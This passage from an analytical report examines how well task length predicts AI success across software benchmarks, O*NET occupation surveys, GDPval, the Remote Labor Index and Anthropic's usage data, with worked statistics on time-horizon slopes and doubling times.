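The relation seems to disappear on another set of software tasks, SWE-Lancer, which contains about 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork with real payments totaling more than $1 million. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it. He had expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and he still didn't know why it failed.

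Price is probably a weak proxy for task length, because it depends on the hourly rate as well as the hours, and a client who sets it before the work starts is guessing at both. Even engineers who estimate time directly can be far off. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, annotators judged how long each fix would take someone who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors attempt four of the fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

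Even if price is only a noisy proxy for hours, however, it should still correlate weakly with success. Suppose price has a correlation of 0.5 with hours, and hours have a correlation of 0.37 with success, which is what the R² of 0.14 for one-to-eight-hour tasks implies. Price and success would then have a correlation of about 0.19 (ignoring the minus sign), which should be visible among 1,400 jobs. Kwa gives no figure, so "doesn't correlate" may include a weak correlation. Price might also reflect scarce skills more than hours, but then expensive jobs should be harder, and models should still fail them more often. The result remains unexplained, and it is a reason for caution when forecasters have records of what work costs but not of how long it takes.

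### Whether each doubling means the same

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, the α in their formula, have no units. But after they stretched and shifted these estimates to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on its tasks, with hours as labels.

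*How to game the METR plot* reproduces the exponential trend from each model's overall score alone. The suite's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings, and are spread fairly evenly over them. Each doubling therefore contains about 6% of the tasks, and a model that passes another 6% doubles its horizon. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that this is roughly where the exponential comes from, since scores have risen at a steady rate. The researcher added that converting scores to horizons makes sense only because models consistently find longer tasks harder. The conversion relies on length because a score alone doesn't show which tasks a model passed.

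Gregory Lewis is more sceptical in *General capability* (2026). Claims that AI is accelerating, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius provide for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale is available for AI capability. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores four. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gets its intervals from an assumption about the shape of the curve linking ability to scores, much as IQ does.

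Time horizons come in real units, but Lewis thinks taking them literally leads to absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs grows explosively as a task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't memorized the times tables takes many times longer over them than an adult does, and the adult might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves quickly. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of capability than the horizon itself, and steady growth in the logarithm means steady progress in capability.

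METR's researchers don't claim that doubling an agent's time horizon doubles its usefulness. One of them, replying to a similar objection under *How to game the METR plot*, argued that a person working with an agent that has twice the horizon would step in half as often, but would face about twice as much code and a more complicated failure each time. On tasks much longer than the horizon, the researcher wouldn't be surprised if the person worked only about 1.2 times faster.

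Lewis's objection matters little for ranking tasks by when AI will manage them, because a forecaster can compare a horizon in hours with a task's length in hours without knowing how much capability an hour represents. It matters more for predicting dates, which assumes that the next doubling will come about as easily as the last. Doublings came more easily than usual in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

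Lewis also doubts that all of the acceleration in 2024 was real. METR's suite combines single-step tasks with longer ones, and the longer ones may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If so, the same rate of improvement would look faster once models had mastered the short tasks. In an experiment that fits this idea, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis would rather judge AI's progress by economic measures such as unemployment or what customers pay, because people understand them, but admits that they lag behind.

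### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot* mainly criticizes METR's original suite for having only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range where most of the best models' horizons fell in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours and none of the six that took two to four. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post's author guesses that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. With so few tasks, nobody can tell whether the model failed because of their length or their subject.

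The post also warns that the tasks' topics are public. Most of the tasks that are one and a half to three and a half hours long involve cybersecurity or machine learning, skills that AI companies train for anyway. A company could raise its model's time horizon with a little more of that training, even if the model didn't generally improve on longer work.

METR's later analysis shows how much a few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon. Counting only the private tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of the difference comes from the publicly available machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the research problems. METR thinks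 the drop probably just reflects the noise in estimates based on so few tasks.

METR's researchers largely accept the criticism. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reduced the uncertainty somewhat, lowering the top of the range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated.

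Kwa defends the long-run trend, which depends on tasks that differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. An error in one model's horizon affects a forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. In the original study's example, which starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, AI reaches month-long tasks in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be about seven months later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

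Sparse data can also distort the estimated doubling time. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that the lengths of most of the longer tasks are only estimates. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

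## How well length predicts success within other occupations

The largest test of whether task length also predicts success outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing and AI. They published it in March 2026 and released a larger version in July.

The title describes two ways automation could arrive. If the success curve is steep, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks shorter than its time horizon and nearly always fails at longer ones. As the horizon grows, AI quickly goes from useless to reliable at one group of tasks after another, like a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, AI does about equally well on short and long tasks, and each new generation of models does a little better on all of them, like a rising tide.

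### How the study worked

The researchers began with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. They asked GPT-4 whether a text-only chatbot could save an average worker more than 10% of the time on each one, and kept the 11,768 tasks that passed. GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each task, with a limit of 150 words. It also checked that each scenario required only a written answer and contained all the necessary information, and rewrote those that failed.

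Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered the scenarios in at most 700 words. The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each judge confirmed that a scenario was realistic and typical of the task, then rated five models' answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant average quality and a 9 superior quality. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or above as success.

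The judges also estimated how long each task would take a person. The study used these estimates as its task lengths and did not time anyone doing the work. The median was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ran from half an hour to 25 hours. One five-minute task was to write out three restaurant bills by hand after the till had crashed, with happy-hour discounts and separate taxes on food and alcohol. One week-long task was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

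The July version covers 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks. It has 60,845 ratings, and 60% of them count as successes.

### A much flatter curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted a success curve like METR's:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

T is the task length in minutes, and the slope β is negative if longer tasks are harder. Because the logarithm has base 10, β is the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times as long. The estimate is −0.27, with a standard error of 0.017. At that slope, an AI that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks should succeed at about 53% of ten-hour tasks.

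When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve on METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, which would lower a 60% success rate to 34% when tasks are ten times longer. They don't say whether they fitted one curve to all of METR's models together, which would flatten the curve by mixing strong and weak models. The slope of 0.86 used earlier for METR's separately fitted models is in natural logarithms. It equals about 2.0 per tenfold increase in length, which would lower 60% to 17%. So the gap between the two studies may well be larger than the fourfold gap that Mertens and colleagues report.

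Pooling results from different models doesn't explain the paper's flat curve, which had a slope of −0.25 even after allowing for differences between models. Allowing for differences between occupations instead gave a slope of only −0.17. This second figure is more relevant to forecasting which parts of a job AI will take over first, because it comes from comparing tasks within the same occupation. It implies that if AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length, it would succeed at 56% of tasks ten times as long in the same job.

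Average success falls steadily with length, but length predicts very poorly whether any particular answer will be good enough. The curve's pseudo-R², which measures how much better it predicts individual results than a constant guess of 60%, is about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging hides how weak the prediction is, as it did in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues sorted the scenarios into ten groups by length and drew a straight line through the groups' average success rates. The line accounted for 91% of the variation between groups, but only 37% when they used 82 narrower groups.

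The quality required affects AI's chance of success far more than task length does. On a three-hour task, the fitted curves for models released in 2025 give a 63% chance of a minimally sufficient answer, 53% for an average one and 30% for a superior one. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to superior lowers the log-odds of success by about 1.4, as much as making the task about 100,000 times longer would.

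### Differences between job families

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each of O\*NET's job families, its broad groups of occupations. In the July version, the steepest slope is −0.39, for personal care and service. Slopes are about zero for legal work, healthcare support, and installation and repair. Computer and mathematical work has a slope of −0.29, close to the average for all work. The families also differ in overall success rates, which the next section covers.

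It is hard to tell how much the slopes differ because some job families have few ratings. In the March version, which had 17,205 ratings, the slope for personal care was −0.93, and the researchers singled it out as the notable exception to the rising tide. In the July version, which had three and a half times as much data, the slope shrank by more than half. The July figure is at the edge of the 95% interval for the March estimate, which had a standard error of 0.27.

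Estimates near zero are just as uncertain. In March, the legal slope was −0.04, based on 250 ratings, with a 95% interval from about −0.67 to 0.59. For installation and repair, the interval ran from −1.27 to 1.01, which includes the slope the researchers found in METR's data. If the number of ratings has since grown evenly across job families, the intervals are now a little over half their March width, and a repair slope as steep as −0.6 is still possible.

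So we can't conclude that length makes no difference to legal work in particular. More reliably, the large families, such as management, office work and computing, have slopes far shallower than METR's. In March, these three had slopes between −0.17 and −0.31, with standard errors of about 0.1.

### Why the horizon seems to double every 2.7 months

Mertens and colleagues then added each model's release date to the formula, using only the models that were among the best when they came out:

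log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 + 0.411 R − 0.308 log₁₀ T

R is the number of years between the start of 2023 and the model's release. Each year adds 0.411 to the log-odds of success at every task length. For tasks that AI completes 50% to 70% of the time, this raises the success rate by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

The time horizon grows much faster than that. To keep the chance of success at 50% as R rises by one year, the term for length has to offset the extra 0.411. Log₁₀ T must therefore rise by 0.411/0.308, or 1.33, and the task must be about 22 times as long. That is 4.4 doublings in a year, or one every 2.7 months. In general,

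doubling time = log₁₀ 2 × |β| / δ

where δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. For a given δ, the flatter the curve, the faster the horizon doubles. The table keeps the yearly gain at 0.411 and changes only the slope.

| Slope per tenfold increase in length | Doubling time of the horizon | Success after a year, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.9 months | 69% |
| −0.31 (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.7 months | 69% |
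| −1.08 (their estimate from METR's data) | 9.5 months | 69% |
| −2.00 (about METR's own curves) | 17.6 months | 69% |

AI improves equally fast in every row, but the doubling time varies almost twentyfold. A doubling time of 2.7 months here and one of 3.6 months in METR's newest data represent different rates of progress. A horizon that doubles every 2.7 months grows about 22-fold in a year. On a curve with a slope of −1.08, that growth would raise success on a task that AI completes 60% of the time to about 86%, not 69%.

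This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate at a given length. A flat curve can produce odd horizons. By the July formula, a leading model released in July 2025 has a 50% horizon of about 950 hours, or nearly six working months, though almost no task in the survey was close to that long. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released the following month, at about two hours and 17 minutes.

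A flat curve also makes the horizon very sensitive to the standard of success. In the March version, the leading models of spring 2024 had a horizon of roughly three hours for minimally sufficient answers and of nine minutes for answers of average quality.

Task length still has some effect on forecast dates. By the July formula, AI reaches any given success rate about nine months later on a task ten times as long. But going from sufficient to superior work would take more than three years at the same pace, so the required quality matters more to a forecast than the task's length.

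### What the tide would bring by 2029

The formula assumes that new models improve by the same amount on short and long tasks, and the data support this. Models released in 2025 beat older ones, but the slope of success against task length was practically identical. Model size, however, made more difference on short tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a clear advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, but the advantage was about half as large, in log-odds, on week-long tasks.

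If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect that by 2029 AI will complete most of the tasks they studied at a minimally sufficient level 80% to 95% of the time. The July formula gives success rates of about 94% for a five-minute task, 90% for a three-hour task and 87% for a 40-hour task at the start of that year. The three-hour task wouldn't reach 99% until late 2034. These dates depend on the shape of the curve near 100%, where there is little data, but a different type of curve gave similar projections.

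The researchers call their projections an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and algorithms may improve more slowly. Calling them an upper bound seems too confident. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and METR's measurements of software work since then show no clear slowdown.

The study also warns against reading a success rate as the share of work that employers can automate. The sample probably overrepresents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit, and those occupations may be easier to automate. The scenarios include information that an employer would have to collect and give to the AI, and the study leaves out the cost of deploying AI.

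### Why the curve might be flat

The survey has no tasks as easy as those in METR's suite that take people a few seconds. Those tasks seem to make METR's curve only slightly steeper. When Mertens and colleagues left out METR's shortest tasks, the slope went only from −1.08 to −0.99.

Careless judges don't seem to be the cause either. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because of failed attention checks, repetitive ratings and other warning signs. In the remaining data, the slope was almost the same for people who had failed one attention check as for people who had failed none. The order of the answers had more effect. The slope was −0.36 in an early wave of the survey, when the order was fixed, and flattened to −0.24 after the researchers began to randomize it.

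Errors in the task lengths are a more serious possibility. If some tasks recorded as taking ten hours really take two, and some recorded as taking two really take ten, the tasks recorded as long will seem easier than they should, and the curve will flatten. Mertens and colleagues tested this by starting with a slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the lengths. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large. METR (2026) found a spread in its own researchers' estimates that implies a median error of about a factor of two.

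But this test treats the judges' estimates as exact before adding errors to them. The estimates already contain errors, so the true lengths must be closer together than the recorded ones. Random errors shrink a slope to its true value multiplied by the share of the variation in recorded length (on a logarithmic scale) that is real. By a rough calculation from the spread of the judges' estimates, a median error of only about 2.4 would make three quarters of that variation noise, which is enough to turn −1.08 into −0.27.

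Errors in the length estimates could account for a good part of the flatness, but probably not all of it. If they did explain all of it, the middle 80% of true lengths would span only a factor of seven, which is hard to believe of tasks that range from restaurant bills to leadership programmes. If the judges were about as accurate as METR's researchers, roughly half of the variation in the estimates would be real and the true slope would be around −0.5. The judges may well be less accurate, because they were estimating the lengths of imaginary tasks.

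Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work may matter more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, such as finding a bug, while much of the work in the survey can be done acceptably in many ways. This fits the theory that the slope reflects how many dependent steps longer tasks add, since one serious bug may stop a program from running, while a training plan may still be usable with one weak section. In the survey, the slope for computer work is also as shallow as for other occupations, which suggests that METR's curve is steep because of the form of its tasks rather than their subject.

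*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated how difficult tasks from several benchmarks are for AI by looking at which models completed them, then converted difficulty into human time using METR's tasks as the reference. As estimated time increased, success fell much more steeply on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on GDPval, OpenAI's set of open-ended professional tasks from 44 occupations.

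However, the times in that comparison come from the models' own results, so it shows only how sharply success drops as tasks get harder for AI, not whether length predicts success. The curve was also flatter on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions with automatic scoring, so open-ended work can't be the only reason for a shallow slope. Nguyen and Fithian also mention that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos.

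### Could the study's design flatten the curve?

The scenarios are self-contained, which probably helps AI most on long tasks. A real training specialist designing the leadership programme would spend much of the week finding out what supervisors need, what the union will accept and what the sites can spare. The scenario supplies the budget, the limit on time away from work and the required parts. If the judge's estimate of a week includes this research, the study records a week-long task but tests the AI on a much shorter one. This hardly applies to the restaurant bills, where the prices and tax rates are all the information needed.

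The limit on the answer's length has a similar effect. GPT-5 was instructed to write scenarios that a person could answer well in three pages, and the models had 700 words. An answer that short can describe a leadership programme but can't contain the curriculum, selection forms and coaching schedule that someone would produce in a week. The model therefore doesn't have to keep a long piece of work consistent, which is supposed to be what makes long tasks difficult. The limit could also have the opposite effect, since some judges may have marked down answers to the longest tasks for being too thin. This effect is probably smaller, because judges saw only the scenario and the answer, with no finished piece of work for comparison.

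Mistakes in long work are also harder to see. One model charged two restaurant customers $6 each for half of a dish that cost $6 in total after the discount, which the judge could spot by adding up the bill. But no judge can tell from reading 700 words whether a nine-month programme will produce good supervisors. Judges did catch some vague answers, including a hotel roster described as within its labour budget but with no hours shown. Still, if they miss more faults in longer work, the measured success rate on long tasks will be too high.

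The filter for tasks that AI can help with removed 37% of O\*NET tasks before the survey began. That raises the average success rate, but it flattens the curve of success against length only if the removed tasks that AI would have failed were mostly long. O\*NET doesn't record task lengths, so nobody can check this. I am more worried by the rule that GPT-5 had to rewrite any scenario that needed outside information or action, because long tasks are more likely to need both.

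Most of these features flatten the survey's curve, so the slope for work that AI actually carries out is probably steeper than −0.27. OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents, mentioned earlier, give some idea of how much steeper. The agents' log-odds of success were about 0.46 lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four. Task length doubles between those groups, so at the same rate a tenfold increase would lower the log-odds by about 1.5, which is much closer to METR's slope than to the survey's. This compares only two groups of tasks at one company, and most of the work was technical. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for agents doing complete tasks in management, sales or law.

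## Why tasks of equal length differ in difficulty across kinds of work

The slope of a success curve shows how success changes with task length within one kind of work. Forecasts for whole occupations also depend on the curve's level, which is how likely AI is to succeed at one kind of work compared with another at the same task length. Levels can differ widely. In an example from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), programs surpassed people at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019, although people spend hours at a time on all three. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, job families differed in overall success as well as in slope, but the models only had to write short answers. The differences are much larger when AI has to operate software or produce drawings and videos.

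### Time horizons in other fields

METR's July 2025 study estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments. Each benchmark had published scores for many AI systems and some way of estimating how long its tasks take people. Some of these estimates were rough. For coding-contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa took the times from personal preparation for job interviews: eight minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For driving, METR converted distances into minutes at assumed speeds. If Tesla's software drove for an hour without the driver taking over, METR counted that as success on an hour-long task.

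METR fitted its usual success curve to benchmarks with results by task or by difficulty, adjusting for multiple-choice questions that a model can get right by guessing. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed the same slope as on its software tasks and found the time horizon that would produce that score.

OSWorld, the test of simple computer chores, gives a rough example. The median task took people 112 seconds, but they succeeded only 72% of the time, so METR divided the lengths by 0.72, which makes the median about two and a half minutes. If the best AI system completes 40% of tasks of that length, and its success rate falls with task length as it does for software, its horizon is about 1.6 minutes. The best models at the time typically had a horizon of 100 minutes on software, about 60 times as long.

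In mathematics contests, science questions, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, so computer use was about two years behind.

With METR's usual slope, this gap means that an agent that completes 80% of software tasks of a given length would complete only 7% to 14% of computer-use tasks of the same length. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters of a sample of 550 failures, but these may not fully explain the gap, because horizons were about as short on WebArena, a test of web browsing in which agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image of it.

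Growth rates also differed. The horizon on mathematics contests doubled in about three months, while the horizon for Tesla's driving software took about 20 months. The driving figures cover only Tesla, and METR noted that Waymo, another self-driving company, was probably far ahead.

These horizons are less certain than METR's software horizons, especially when they are far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks. To get a 100-minute horizon on OSWorld, a model would have to complete about 96% of tasks of median length, while people completed 72% of tasks overall, so a few faulty tasks could hide a long horizon. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Each model's horizons on different benchmarks mostly fell within about a factor of ten of its overall horizon, but benchmarks with longer tasks tended to give longer horizons. OSWorld's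 short tasks may therefore explain some of the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use, but probably not all of it.

### Long videos and short ones

METR left video understanding out of its main comparison because video length was too weak a predictor of difficulty. On one benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from those results that the model's success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of eight to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

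Most of a long video may be irrelevant to a question about it. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions in a benchmark that marks the parts of each video a person needs to see to answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question about a video doesn't grow with the video's length. A question might depend on three moments whether the video lasts a minute or an hour. In the formula from Mertens and colleagues, γ would then be close to zero, meaning that longer tasks have almost no extra critical actions.

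Video length differs from task length, though, because someone with a video player can skip to the relevant part and may need only a few minutes to answer a question about an hour of footage. So these results leave open whether questions that take people longer are harder for AI. They do show that a forecaster can go wrong by using the size of the material, such as the associate's 4,000 documents, as a substitute for the time people spend on it.

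### What later models have done to the gap

In January 2026, METR repeated the estimate that horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Models have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes that model as setting a new standard for computer and browser use. But higher computer-use scores don't show that the gap has narrowed, because software horizons have grown too.

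Computer use would need 5.6 extra doublings to close a 50-fold gap. If the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the computer-use horizon every three months, that would take more than eight years. Even so, the gap matters less as both horizons grow. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about right and the old ratio still holds, the best models now have a computer-use horizon of between 18 minutes and an hour, long enough to cover many office chores. However, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to the original test, rates 44% of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour as hard for agents.

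### Two tests built from paid work

Comparing OpenAI's GDPval with the Remote Labor Index is more useful for forecasting which jobs AI will automate, because both use the kind of work that employers and clients pay for, and their tasks take people hours or days.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Experts in each occupation then compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, spending over an hour per comparison on average. The AI succeeds if the expert rates its work at least as good as the professional's.

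Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original paper, with 47.6%. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. A newer ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it scores models relative to one another, so it doesn't show how often they match a professional.

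For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 projects, each with a written brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

The best agent in the original paper, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a new high of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 projects.

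| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average task length | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Median task length | 5 hours (220 graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Success | An expert rates the AI's work as good as a professional's or better | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's |
| Best result in the original 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best result, February 2026 | 74% | 4.2% |
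| Best result, July 2026 | No comparable figure | 15.8% |

Task length explains only a small part of the difference between GPT-5's scores of 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Remote Labor Index tasks are on average about four times as long. With METR's slope for success rate against task length, that would lower the score from 39% to about 16%, still far above 1.7%. With the flatter slope from Mertens and colleagues, the score would fall only to 35%.

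Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers that take an average of two hours. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. Of the three tests, APEX-Agents had the shortest tasks but the middle score. This comparison is less reliable, because the makers of APEX-Agents deliberately made its tasks hard for models and used an AI to grade the answers.

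### Why the scores are so far apart

The standard of success doesn't explain the gap. If anything, GDPval's is stricter, because an employer could still use some AI work that loses to the professional's. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The Remote Labor Index evaluators know which work came from the AI, which may make them harsher, but they spend only about 11 minutes on each judgment and may miss faults.

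Missing information doesn't explain it either. Both tests supply everything the worker needs and leave out work that involves talking to clients or colleagues. (When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions, GPT-5 did worse.)

Tasks differ greatly in what the worker has to produce. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, such as a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to judge the work by looking or listening, so many of the projects are in design, animation, architecture and audio. One requires a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

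AI's failures on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the AI's work and missing parts in 36%. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Many of these mistakes would be obvious to a person looking at the result, but agents struggled to check images, 3D models and games. Their few successes came mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and charts that required only code.

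GDPval shows a milder version of the same weakness. GPT-5 did best of all models on plain text and lost mainly because of formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to convert its files to images and look at them, it did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. This and other improvements to the instructions and setup raised its success rate by about five percentage points.

The early Remote Labor Index scores were also too low because of the test's setup. Brand and Burnham report that agents at first had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticized each draft. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes, so the rise overstates how much the models improved. The agents still lacked some of the freelancers' tools, such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on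 the Linux computers the agents used.

The hours in the two tests also go to different kinds of work, and AI is not equally good at both. Freelancers spend them on manual work in specialist software, while lawyers spend them exercising judgment about a few documents. Judging from the ten public projects, Brand and Burnham think the freelance work takes so long because it involves a lot of fiddly detail. The earbuds took a freelancer 60 hours, and a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. An experienced lawyer's two hours can cost more than many of the freelance projects, which had a median price of $200.

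### Length within each test

On GDPval, models succeeded most often on tasks of up to two hours, and their success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that the time horizon doesn't suit this kind of work. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly, but AI still can't do it. Yet models finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours.

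Longer projects of the same kind could still be harder, because combining different kinds of work can hide the effect of length. Suppose AI completes 5% of short music projects and 2% of long ones, along with 40% of short coding projects and 20% of long ones. If nine in ten of the short projects are music but only half of the long ones are, overall success is 8.5% on short projects and 11% on long ones. The overall success rate rises with length even though longer projects are harder in both fields. These numbers are invented, and the real data include only 38 successes for the best model, too few to separate the kinds of work.

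A forecaster who used length to rank the difficulty of a graphic designer's tasks would rate a quick retouch that AI can't do as easier than a long illustration that it can.

### What people actually use AI for

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) measures how success varies with task length in the work people bring to Anthropic's AI, Claude. It uses a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million records from the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software, all from November 2025. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the task had succeeded.

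Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, as it does in METR's data. Claude succeeded half the time on API tasks of about 3.5 hours and on Claude.ai tasks of about 19 hours, compared with about two hours in METR's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of these conversations.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. People can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, so some of the success is due to them. They also tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to handle.

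Users' choice of tasks can have a large effect on the measured horizon. Suppose users are r times as likely to bring a task that Claude can do as one that it can't. The odds of success in the conversations are then r times the odds on all tasks, which multiplies the horizon by r^(1/0.86) on a curve with METR's slope. An r of about seven would be enough to turn two hours into 19, even if users gave no help during the task. For the API's horizon, an r of about 1.6 would be enough. Neither figure is implausible for people who have learned from experience what Claude is good at.

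Experience seems to help. The March 2026 Economic Index report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on the same types of task and with the same model, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Experienced users may write better instructions or be better at choosing which tasks to bring.

Claude's judgment of its own success is another possible source of error. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI to grade the Remote Labor Index, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Chat transcripts are easier to grade than 3D models, but they often don't show whether the user could use the result.

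Anthropic's figures are therefore good evidence about the work people already give to AI. They probably overstate how well AI would do on the rest of a job, which includes tasks nobody thought worth trying with it.

### Using a horizon from one field in another

The time horizon measured on software tasks is a reasonable first guess for the horizon in other work that is done mostly in text and has clear answers. In METR's comparison, horizons for mathematics, science questions and programming were within a factor of about four of one another.

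The growth rate of task horizons seems to carry over between kinds of work better than their length does. Computer-use horizons were much shorter than software horizons but grew about as fast. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, which added about 2.0 to the log-odds of success. A horizon doubling every 2.7 months would add the same amount on METR's curve, although the better setup accounts for some of the rise. Tesla's driving software is a reason not to assume that every field keeps pace.

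Applying a time horizon measured on one kind of work to another can put a forecast off by years. In the bookkeeper example, the horizon had to double four more times to cover the year-end books, which would take a little over 14 months at the current pace. If closing the books meant working through accounting software on a screen, with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, it would take another 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, and the forecast would move from 14 months to about three years.

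Testing AI on a sample of the actual work would show how often it succeeds at tasks of that length. Estimating its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, also requires a slope, the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose AI completes 30% of a firm's two-hour accounting tasks. Its horizon for accounting is about 45 minutes with METR's slope but about five seconds with the slope from Mertens and colleagues. The 30% success rate is more useful than either horizon for deciding whether to hand those tasks to AI.

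## How messiness lowers success at a given length

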